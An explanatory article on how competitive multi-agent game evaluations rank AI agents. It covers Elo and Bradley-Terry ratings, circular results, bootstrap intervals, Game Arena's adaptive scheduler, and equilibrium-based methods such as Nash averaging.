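# When competitive multi-agent evaluations give trustworthy rankings of AI agents

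## How AI agents are ranked by playing against one another

In a competitive multi-agent evaluation, AI agents play games against one another and an evaluator ranks them by the results. An agent is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a chess engine or a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) that receives the position as text and replies with a move. The games include chess, poker, bargaining games, and social deduction games such as Werewolf, in which a hidden minority must deceive the majority to win. The evaluator usually produces a leaderboard with one number per agent. Developers use these numbers to pick the best version of a system they are training, and outsiders use them to compare different companies' models.

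### Why evaluators turned to games

Most tests of AI are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They become less useful over time, partly because of saturation, which is when the best models all score about the same and can no longer be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks (standard tests that many developers report) and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from a test of that size. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks did so, too few to settle the question.

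Test questions also leak into training data, often in reworded forms that are hard to spot. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded equivalents of test questions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The researchers then trained models on reworded questions from half of a reasoning benchmark, mixed in at about the rate found in real data. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In wider experiments, such gains mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks, so a higher score need not mean better reasoning.

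The Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform where language models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced it, argues that games remain useful as tests because they get harder as the opponents get stronger. A model can memorise chess openings, but a game soon moves beyond them. The rules also determine who won, so the game needs no human or AI judge. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such judges' verdicts are noisy and tend to favour long answers.

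The drawback is that the score is relative. An 80% win rate means little without information about the opponents. If every agent in the opponent pool (the set of agents that a ranked agent played against) improves by the same amount, win rates may not change, and if they all share a weakness that none of them can exploit, it will not show up in the results.

### From single games to a rating

A single game is weak evidence because luck or moving first may decide it, so evaluators have each pair of agents play many games and swap sides. In a round robin, every agent plays every other agent. The results form a win-rate matrix, a table showing how often each agent beats each of the others.

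Games with more than two players need an extra step. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten language models, most of them small, through 4,588 matches across 22 social games. When several models played in the same match, each playing for itself, the paper compared every pair of players separately. The player with the higher score won, and a tie counted as half a win for each.

Suppose now that agents A, B and C each play 100 games against each of the others, with these results:

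| Wins of ↓ against → | A | B | C | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 75 | 90 | 165 |
| B | 25 | – | 75 | 100 |
| C | 10 | 25 | – | 35 |

The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess, condenses such a table into one number per agent. The difference between two numbers predicts how often one agent beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Agents with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 191 points raises the chance to 75%, and a lead of 382 points raises it to 90%, so ratings of 1191, 1000 and 809 reproduce the table above. In its original form, Elo updates an agent's rating after each game by K × (result − predicted probability), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often 16 or 32. If C beats A after being given a 10% chance, then with K = 32, C gains 0.9 × 32, or about 29 points, and A loses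 the same number.

A running update depends on the order of the games, which makes sense for a human player who improves over the years and less sense for a program that stays the same. Most evaluators of AI agents instead fit the statistical model behind Elo, the Bradley-Terry model, to all results at once. Give each agent a positive strength s, where s = 10^(R/400). The formula above then becomes

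P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

and the log-likelihood of the table, with w_ij standing for the number of times i beat j, is

log L = Σ w_ij × ln( s_i / (s_i + s_j) )

summed over every ordered pair. The best-fitting strengths are those that make log L as large as possible. With equal strengths the example table has a log-likelihood of −207.9. With strengths in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, which correspond to the ratings just given, it is −145.0, and no other ratio does better.

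*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) recounts that Ernst Zermelo introduced the model and a simple procedure for finding the strengths in 1929, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. The procedure starts with every strength at 1. It then divides each agent's total wins by a sum over its opponents, in which each opponent contributes the number of games the two agents played divided by the sum of their strengths. The first pass gives A 165 / (50 + 50) = 1.65, B 1.00 and C 0.35. Repeating the calculation with the new strengths brings their ratio closer to 9 : 3 : 1.

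*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that this leads to a unique answer if and only if the results are strongly connected, meaning that however the agents are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other. An undefeated agent breaks this condition, and the likelihood then keeps rising as that agent's rating goes to infinity. In SocialGym, He and colleagues keep the ratings finite by adding a small penalty for extreme ones.

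Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary. SocialGym sets the average at 1000, while Game Arena sets its weakest chess player at 0. Neither choice shows whether the agents play well. To find out, He and colleagues added a player that picks its moves at random. In simple matrix games such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, the median model was rated just 10 points above the random player, partly because random play is hard to beat in some of those games. Two of the ten models were rated clearly below it.

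### Where one number fails

The results in the table above were chosen so that ratings could reproduce them exactly. If A had beaten C in 80 games instead of 90, no set of ratings would reproduce all three results. The best fit would put A about 149 points above B, and B the same distance above C. It would predict that A beats B 70% of the time and C 85% of the time, when the true figures are 75% and 80%. The fit would still preserve each agent's total number of wins. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved that this holds whenever all pairs carry equal weight, so many different win-rate matrices lead to identical ratings.

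Win totals can hide which agents beat which. Suppose A beats B in 90 of 100 games, B beats C in 90 of 100, and C beats A in 90 of 100. Circular results like these are called intransitive. Each agent has won 100 of its 200 games, so all three get the same rating, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is off by 40 percentage points. Playing more games at these win rates would only make the evaluator more certain that the three ratings are equal.

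Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for when Elo can describe a table. For every three agents A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must multiply to 1. In the first example, the product is 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. In the circle, it is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

Real results rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model on eight large sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and human votes between chatbots, and rejected it for all eight. In six of them, Elo or a close relative still predicted the next game better than more flexible methods that can represent circles, where A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. A false model can still forecast well, particularly when each player has played few games and a flexible method has little data to learn from.

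### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

A trustworthy ranking can mean one that would come out the same if the games were rerun, which depends on how many games are played. Two equally strong agents that play 100 games will finish 60–40 or further apart about 6% of the time, and a 60–40 result corresponds to an Elo gap of 70 points. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) worked out how many games guarantee a correct ranking under one game-theoretic method. Their bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest payoff difference that matters, so halving that difference quadruples the number of games. In SocialGym, rankings from two random halves of the competitive games agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but reliability was only 0.55 for the two games about forming alliances.

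A ranking can pass this check and still predict nothing, as the circle shows. The second meaning is that the ranking predicts results against opponents an agent has not yet played. If a new agent, D, scores 50% against B over 100 games, it gets B's rating of 1000, and the formula gives it a 25% chance of beating A. That forecast is right if A beats B because A is the better player overall, but wrong if A is exploiting a flaw in B that D does not share.

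He and colleagues sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups, then compared the model's actual win rate against each group with the rate implied by the ratings. The two rates were within two percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 comparisons. But results against all those opponents had already been used to set the ratings. For GPT-5-mini, the top model, every opponent was in the "weaker" group, so agreement was nearly automatic because the fitted ratings reproduce each model's total wins. The check makes large cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, less likely among these ten models, but it doesn't test whether the ratings would predict results against a new one.

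Third, the ranking might order agents by the quality one cares about, though a game's name can mislead about which quality it tests. SocialGym classifies Sheriff of Nottingham, a game of smuggling, bribes and inspections, as a bluffing game. Qwen3-1.7B, the model that finished last overall, came first in it while hardly bluffing. It put contraband in 2% of its bags as a merchant and opened about four bags in five as sheriff. Most of the other models put contraband in more than 60% of their bags, so honesty and constant searching probably worked well against these particular opponents. The ranking may well be repeatable, but it does not measure skill at deception.

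Researchers usually check what a rating means by comparing it with outside tests. The overall SocialGym rating has rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.83 with two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, but only 0.17 and 0.28 with two tests of respect for private information. These correlations are imprecise because they come from ten models, but the difference is large, and the leaderboard would mislead a reader who used it to judge how well models respect private information.

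### What winning measures

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that winning means doing well. This is true in zero-sum games such as chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so the assumption does not hold.

Counting the higher score as a win turns a mixed-motive game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma into a contest. In each round, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. An agent that always defects can never finish behind its opponent, so it never loses a match under this scoring. Yet over ten rounds two such agents earn only 10 points each, while two cooperators would earn 30 each. For a related reason, He et al. leave four games of cooperation and coordination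 out of their Elo table, though they keep the Prisoner's Dilemma in it. They note that the win rates they report for the four games do not show how often the players succeeded together.

For safety, it matters to distinguish an agent's capability, which is what it can do when the task calls for it, from its disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Competitions mostly aim to measure capability, and their designers try to keep disposition from affecting the results. In Game Arena's poker matches, the instructions tell each model to maximise its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that a model might otherwise reasonably play to protect its bankroll or to entertain, and its results would understate its strength. The Werewolf instructions likewise tell each player to put the team's victory above its own survival.

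A model that lies well as a werewolf is following instructions, so its success is little evidence that it would lie to a user. A poor result is also ambiguous, because the win rate doesn't show whether the model is unable to deceive or just disinclined to.

### Three views on how to rank

Researchers disagree about how to turn a win-rate matrix into a trustworthy ranking. Some think a single rating is good enough if it is fitted to enough games between enough agents, and they value its simplicity. Others would weight opponents by how often they would be chosen at a game-theoretic equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), or treat the results as votes, so that adding clones (near-copies of an existing entrant) cannot shift the ranking. A third group argues that the pool's own results are not enough, however they are analyzed, and that agents must also face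 outside opponents, including some trained to measure their exploitability (how much they lose to an opponent that plays the best possible reply to them). *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens, gives an example that supports the third view. One training method ranked first against each of the four outside opponents, although its agents had finished near the bottom of the pool's own playoff.

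## The case for one rating fitted to many games

Defenders of a single rating accept that it cannot represent circular results. They argue that one rating per agent will still put the agents in nearly the right order if they play enough games under fair conditions and the ratings come with accurate error bars. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares several ranking methods by how quickly each approaches the correct order as results come in. It reports that Elo has well-known failure modes in theory but reliably reduced ranking error in the experiments. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method, is designed to find ratings whose order contradicts as few of the observed comparisons as possible. It did about as well as Elo on artificial data and significantly better on real scores from Atari games.

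These experiments can't settle the question for competitive games, because the agents never played each other. Each agent did a task alone and the higher score counted as a win, so no agent could exploit another's weaknesses. The researchers also made the artificial data by adding noise to one true ranking. The study by Tang and colleagues is more relevant because it included real contests, where Elo or a closely related method usually predicted the next result best.

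Kaggle Game Arena applies the single-rating view to language models on a large scale. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, calls games an "objective proving ground" for AI. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which launched the platform with Kaggle. Google DeepMind also makes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that led the chess and Werewolf leaderboards at the time. This conflict of interest makes the details of the method matter more than usual. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the code and the complete game records, so outsiders can refit the ratings.

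### Equal conditions

In the tournaments of February 2026, every pair of models played 40 games of chess, with each model playing white in 20 of them to cancel the advantage of moving first. A harness (the software that turns a game position into text and reads the model's reply) gave the model the position and the moves so far, but not a list of legal moves, and prompted it for its strongest move. A model that answered with an illegal move could try again up to three times, and lost the game if every retry was also illegal.

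The chess ratings partly measure how well a model keeps track of the board. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries to finish a game, and often more than ten. Most of the retries came late in the game, when memorised openings no longer help.

Poker needs more protection against luck, because a player with better cards can win while playing worse. Game Arena uses duplicate poker, in which two models play every deal twice and swap cards and seats the second time. If A wins 50 chips with the better hand and B then wins 40 with the same hand, A is 10 chips ahead, and the swap cancels most of the luck of the deal. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, or 20,000 hands, and the ten models played 900,000 hands in total.

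The cancellation is incomplete because models play in sessions of 100 hands and see the full history of the session, including the opponent's cards from earlier hands. As the players react to each other, the two versions of a session diverge, so the same cards arrive in different situations.

### Error bars

The Game Arena researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much luck remains. Suppose A has beaten B by 24 games to 16. The evaluator draws 40 results at random from those 40, putting each one back after drawing it, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. One resample might come out 27–13 and another 22–18. The evaluator does this for every pair, refits all the ratings, and repeats the process hundreds of times. An agent's 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its refitted ratings.

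From the 24–16 result alone, A leads B by 70 Elo points, with an interval from about −35 to 190. Forty games can't establish which of two similar agents is better. A round robin narrows the interval because the model also uses their games against everyone else. If A does better than B against nine shared opponents, the fit rates A above B even if their own match was close. Using this indirect evidence is a large part of the benefit of a single rating, but it is valid only if each agent has a single strength.

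The evaluator also has to choose what to resample. Hands within a poker session depend on one another because the players are learning about each other, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled whole sessions. Treating 20,000 hands as 20,000 independent results could have made the intervals too narrow. With mirrored games, resampling each game separately can make the intervals too wide, because when a deal favours one seat, the two results from it tend to offset each other. In a later Game Arena data set, keeping mirrored games together made the intervals about 10% narrower in poker and 12% in a bargaining game.

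### The chess ratings of February 2026

The table gives the results for eleven models, with the weakest set to zero. The last column comes from a second tournament. In the first, the models all tended to open with the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers reran the contest from 20 popular positions reached after one move by each side.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rating from set openings |
|---|---|---|---|
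| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | 102 |
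| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0–0 | 0 |

The broad order looks reliable. Only the top two models changed places when the openings changed, and their 28-point gap in the first tournament meant a predicted win rate of just 54% for the higher-rated model. The 288-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and o3 is far larger than the noise.

DeepSeek's interval of 0–0 suggests that the researchers shifted every resampled set of ratings to put DeepSeek at zero. Its strength is still uncertain, but the shift would move that uncertainty into every other model's interval. Two models whose intervals overlap may then still have a clear order, so a reader comparing them needs an interval for the difference between their ratings.

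Ratings within the pool only compare the models with each other, so the researchers also matched them against Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels, to measure how good their chess is. They placed the Stockfish levels on a common scale, known as CCRL, using ratings published by engine testers. A model that beats one level and loses to the next belongs somewhere between them on that scale. The estimate is less reliable for models that are weaker or stronger than all the levels with known ratings.

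Stockfish can also estimate each side's chances in any position. By its estimates, the models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead gradually through the middle of the game. This fits the view that the ratings reflect better play over many moves rather than a few lucky blunders.

### Fewer games for settled pairs

Playing a fixed number of games per pair is simple but wasteful. Forty games between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek mostly repeat what the first few showed, while 40 between the two Gemini models are too few to separate them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore called for a scheduler that would concentrate games on pairs whose order is in doubt. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler that Game Arena now uses, with results up to November 2026.

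The unit it counts is the episode, meaning one complete contest, such as a game of chess or a 100-hand poker session. Each pair of models has a maximum of 40 episodes in most games, 80 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 200 in poker, split equally between the two seat orders. About every four minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished episodes of one game and computes a confidence for each pair that has met:

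q = Φ(d / s)

Here d is the size of the gap between the two fitted strengths, s is the standard error of that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the ratio into a number between 0.5 and 1. Roughly, q is the probability that the higher-rated model is stronger, though Plomecka and colleagues caution that it is only a signal for scheduling, not a calibrated probability.

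While q is at most 0.95, the pair keeps its full allowance. Above that, the allowance for each seat order falls from T to

T × (1 − x³), where x = 20 × (q − 0.95)

rounded down to a whole number. Take two chess models with a fitted gap of 100 Elo points and a standard error of 50. The ratio is 2, so q is about 0.977 and x is about 0.55. The allowance falls from 20 episodes to 16 in each seat order. If further results leave the gap at 100 but reduce the standard error to 35, q rises to about 0.998 and the allowance drops to 2. The scheduler orders no more episodes for a pair that has already played more than its allowance. If later results reduce the confidence, the allowance rises again and play resumes.

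By November 11, 2026, 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 episodes across ten games. If every scheduled pair had played its maximum number of episodes, the total would have been 384,200. The scheduler cut that total by 61.7% and reduced the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

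Part of the saving came from a flaw in how the scheduler counted results. In the two team games, where two copies of one model play against two copies of another, it counted each episode as four separate results, so its uncertainty estimates shrank too quickly. This flaw had little effect on the total saving, since the other eight games saved 61.9%.

### Ten games on one leaderboard

Game Arena also combines the ten games into a single rating. Five are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The others are poker, Bargaining, Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves), Word Association (a team game similar to Codenames) and the Coin Game (a team game about collecting coins).

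Chips, boxes and bargaining points have no common unit, so the method reduces every episode to a win, a draw or a loss. It then fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the results, weighting each by 1 divided by the number of results in its game, so that the 29,932 poker episodes together count as much as the 8,838 chess episodes. To keep the scale steady as new models are added, Plomecka and colleagues fix the average rating of 15 older models whose entries have not changed.

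| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2–431.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3–368.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6–363.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1–320.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5–290.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6–285.2 |

The lowest-rated model, GPT-6 Luna, has 77.8 points. Plomecka and colleagues computed intervals for the differences between models and could separate 693 of the 741 pairs, but only 11 of the 38 pairs adjacent in the ranking. The leaderboard can thus separate strong models from middling ones, but often not models one place apart.

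They then recomputed the ranking under six other rules. Three keep the combined Bradley-Terry fit but change the weights: one gives each pair of models equal weight, another gives each category of game equal weight, and the third uses no weights. The other three average the models' predicted win rates, actual win rates or ranks across games. Each rule reversed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs, and no model moved more than five places. The same four models stayed on top under five of the six rules, while the rule based on categories put GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth. The four also stayed on top when the researchers left out any one of the ten games.

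The ranking also changed little as the pool grew. Of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models, only 2 switched order between the first release, which had 23 models, and the November release.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on an arbitrary choice of formula. It is weaker evidence that a single strength is the right way to describe each agent, because all seven rules produce a single order from the same episodes.

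### What the scheduler could miss

The main objection to the scheduler is that it assumes the ratings predict each pair's results, which is the assumption most in need of testing. The confidence q depends on the fitted gap and its standard error, and neither measures how well a pair's own results agree with the ratings. Much of the information about the gap can come from games against other opponents. If A beats nearly everyone and C loses to nearly everyone, the fit will put A far above C even if they have played each other only a few times.

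Suppose C has found a weakness in A and would win 70% of their games, although A is rated 400 points higher, which implies only a 9% chance for C. Over 40 games C would win about 28, and anyone looking at the win-rate matrix would notice. If the scheduler stops after two games, C has a 49% chance of winning both. But luck alone would produce two or three such upsets among 300 pairs with gaps of this size, and the scheduler has no rule for giving those pairs more games. A cycle in which A usually beats a mid-rated model B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A could therefore go unnoticed.

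The problem is smaller for circles among models of similar strength. Models that beat one another in a circle by equal margins get equal ratings, so the scheduler lets them play almost all their games. The problem is also smaller in the live system than in the two-game example, because pairs rated at least 400 points apart in a given game played 6.9 episodes on average. In seven games, C would win four or more 87% of the time, while a player with a 9% chance per game would do so in about one of every 500 seven-game matches. The published records may therefore be enough to reveal a large reversal if someone compares each pair's results with its ratings.

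Simulated tournaments can't settle the objection. Plomecka and colleagues simulated many tournaments of 10 to 50 models, and the scheduler recovered the true order almost as well as a full round robin. But they drew the results from a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each agent a single strength and so rules out true circles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

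Real games provide a better answer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 18 models played a complete chess round robin in which each of the 153 pairs met 40 times, for 6,120 games in all. Plomecka and colleagues replayed this tournament using the scheduler to choose the pairings. Each time it selected a pair, they supplied that pair's next recorded games. They repeated the replay 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games each time. For comparison, they spread the same number of games evenly over all pairs.

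On average, the scheduler stopped after 1,462 games, which saved 76.1% of the games. Its ranking put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% for the even spread. It found the same top five in every replay, while the even spread did so in 54.5% of them. Pairs more than 400 points apart stopped after 2.4 games on average, yet the order of the ratings matched the full tournament for every pair that stopped early.

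The scheduler's ratings, however, typically differed from the full tournament's by 36 points, slightly more than the 34 points for the even spread. The scheduler also put the second-placed model first in 77.5% of the replays. This is weak evidence against it, because the full tournament had separated the top two models by only 6.7 points, with an interval from −62 to 67.

This shows that the scheduler can reproduce a Bradley-Terry ranking of chess models with about a quarter of the games. It does not show that the ranking is free of circles, because the replay was compared only with another Bradley-Terry ranking. Two models counted as being in the same order if their ratings were, regardless of which had won their 40-game match. If C had beaten A 28–12 in the full tournament, both sets of ratings could still have put A on top, which would have counted as agreement. A direct test would compare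 each of the 153 head-to-head results with the win rate that the ratings predict.

Chess may also be an easy case. In November the chess ratings spanned 1,648 points and the Bargaining ratings only 317, so a modest upset is much more likely to change the order in Bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues checked the scheduler against a recorded round robin only for chess. Werewolf does give the view some support, because Game Arena's researchers found circles in small samples of games but none in the full data.

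### When the assumption fails across games

Treating ten games as tests of one strength is a bolder assumption than treating chess that way. Gemini 4 Carbon has played nine of the ten games. It ranks first in six, second in two, and last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads it by 907 points. The combined ratings predict that Carbon beats Fable 5.2 about 60% of the time, but the Dots and Boxes ratings predict that it wins less than 1% of the time in that game. Game Arena also publishes a leaderboard for each game, which would be more useful to a developer choosing a model for one kind of task.

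When agents' relative strengths differ between games, the combined rating also depends on the scheduler. Suppose X beats Y 95% of the time in one game and 50% in another. With 40 episodes of each, X wins 72.5% overall, a lead of about 168 rating points. But the scheduler soon stops lopsided matchups. If it stops the first game after 4 episodes and still runs 40 of the second, X wins about 54% overall, and the lead shrinks to 28 points. Giving each game equal total weight doesn't prevent this, because it balances the games across the whole pool, not within each pair.

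Plomecka and colleagues found this effect in a simulation. They removed one model at a time and let the scheduler add it back, drawing random results from the ratings for each game. The top three models returned with combined ratings 61 to 71 points lower than before. They ruled out sampling noise by replacing the random results with their expected values, which barely changed the outcome. The models' ratings fell because the simulated scheduler spent fewer episodes on lopsided matchups than the live one had, which pulled strong models towards the middle.

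If a single strength fully described each model, the choice of which games to play would affect only the precision of the ratings. Here, that choice moved the ratings by several times the leaderboard's margin of error of about 7 points either way. The bootstrap does not capture this shift, because it resamples the episodes played and keeps the number of episodes for each pair fixed. The ranking changed less. Averaged over all 39 models, a returning model ended 1.3 places from its original rank, compared with 2.7 when the same number of episodes was spread evenly.

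Plomecka and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the rule for cutting games and the maximum for each pair as practical choices, not derived from statistical theory. They acknowledge that the leaderboard assumes a single transitive strength and weights games equally, even if two test much the same skill or one barely distinguishes the models. Five of the ten games are fully visible board games, so that kind of play gets half the weight. They also say that all ratings depend on the pool of models, the set of games, the episodes played and the filters that decide which episodes count. For example, the scheduler ignores episodes from harness sessions that the operators have marked invalid.

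Ratings also depend heavily on the harness. Between the two releases, Game Arena re-entered eight of the older models with an updated harness, and their ratings all rose, by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 45.6 to 146.9, although the model had not changed. Over the same period, the ratings of the 15 models that kept their old entries each moved by at most 27 points.

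## The case for weighting opponents by equilibrium or by votes

A round robin gives every opponent equal weight. Critics of the single rating find this arbitrary, because nobody chose the entrants to represent the opponents an agent will meet later. Developers enter whatever they have built, often several versions of one system. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) adds that an equal average treats all opponents as equally likely, while real opponents favour their strongest strategies. On this view, the ranking method should calculate each opponent's weight from the results.

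### What a copy does to a ranking

In the circle described earlier, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three average 50%. B's developer now enters a second copy of B.

| Win rate of ↓ against → | A | B1 | B2 | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| B1 | 10% | – | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| B2 | 10% | 50% | – | 90% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | – | 37% |

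A now leads and C is last, though no agent has changed. A Bradley-Terry fit is distorted in the same way, putting A about 144 points above C and predicting that A wins 70% of their games, when C actually wins 90%. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that anyone can inflate an agent's rating this way by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when the agents don't beat each other in a circle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many close games against B pull all the ratings closer together.

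When Lanctot and colleagues added eight clones to a pool of eight agents in the simulations for *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, the error in ranking the original eight generally rose. Part of the rise may have occurred simply because the same number of comparisons had to cover twice as many agents.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. The method first converts each win rate p_ij into log-odds:

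a_ij = ln( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) )

A 50% win rate becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, and 10% becomes −2.2. Since i's wins are j's losses, a_ji equals −a_ij, which makes the table antisymmetric.

Now imagine two people playing a game with this table. Each picks an agent, and the first person's payoff is the log-odds of their agent beating the other. They may also pick at random, using a set of weights over the agents. If the first uses weights p and the second uses weights q, the expected payoff is

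Σ p_i a_ij q_j

summed over all pairs. Whatever one person gains the other loses, and two people using the same weights always break even. An equilibrium is therefore a set of weights that no agent can beat on average, which means that for every agent i,

Σ_j a_ij p_j ≤ 0

For the original three agents, this gives three conditions:

- A must not beat the mix: 2.2 × (p_B − p_C) ≤ 0
- B must not beat the mix: 2.2 × (p_C − p_A) ≤ 0
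- C must not beat the mix: 2.2 × (p_A − p_B) ≤ 0

Together they require p_B ≤ p_C ≤ p_A ≤ p_B, so all three weights must be one third.

Adding the copy of B to the pool changes the conditions only by replacing p_B with p_B1 + p_B2. The two copies must share one third of the weight, and any split satisfies the conditions. To choose one, Balduzzi and colleagues take the equilibrium with the highest entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which spreads the weight most evenly. They proved that exactly one such equilibrium exists. In the example, it gives each copy of B one sixth.

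An agent's Nash average is its expected log-odds against an opponent drawn with these weights. For A, this is 2.2/6 + 2.2/6 − 2.2/3 = 0. The other agents also get 0, so they are all tied again.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can safely include every agent, because redundant entrants no longer bias the result. Copies can still change the result when agents tie exactly at the top, although the proof is said to cover copies in general. Suppose A and B split their games evenly, and C loses to A 75% of the time and to B 60% of the time. Any split of the weight between A and B is an equilibrium, and the highest-entropy one gives each of them half. C's Nash average, in log-odds, is then −0.75. If a copy of B is added, the highest-entropy equilibrium gives A, B1 and B2 a third each, which raises C's average to −0.64. This could move C past another agent that does worse against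 B than C does. Exact ties are rare after thousands of games but common when each pair plays only a few.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues also offer a way to predict circular results. Any table of log-odds splits into one part made of differences between ratings and a remainder that contains the circles. Multidimensional Elo approximates the remainder by giving each agent two more numbers, x and y, besides its rating r:

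log-odds of i beating j = r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j

The extra term changes sign when i and j swap places, as log-odds must. If A, B and C have equal ratings and their coordinates (x, y) are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1.59, the extra term is 2.2 for A against B, B against C and C against A, which reproduces the original example. More complicated results require more pairs of numbers.

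Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results for eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Three of them formed a circle:

| Match | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

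Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. But a model with three numbers per agent is almost certain to describe eight agents better than a model with one. Tests by Tang and colleagues suggest that this flexibility often worsens forecasts of the next game. Multidimensional Elo also doesn't produce a ranking, because it gives each agent several numbers. Lanctot and colleagues note that copies of agents can still distort it.

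### More than two players

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly, and all equilibria give a player the same payoff. In other games, equilibria can be hard to compute, and a player's payoff can depend on which equilibrium is used. For instance, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and a car that suits one does badly in the other.

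Marris and colleagues (2022) therefore use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws one strategy for each player from a publicly known distribution. Each player decides whether to accept the draw before seeing it, and the distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better by committing to a fixed strategy instead. These conditions are linear inequalities, which a computer can handle easily, and exactly one such equilibrium has the highest entropy. Marris and colleagues rate a strategy by its average payoff when the mediator assigns it. The same formula gives the Nash average when applied to the highest-entropy Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

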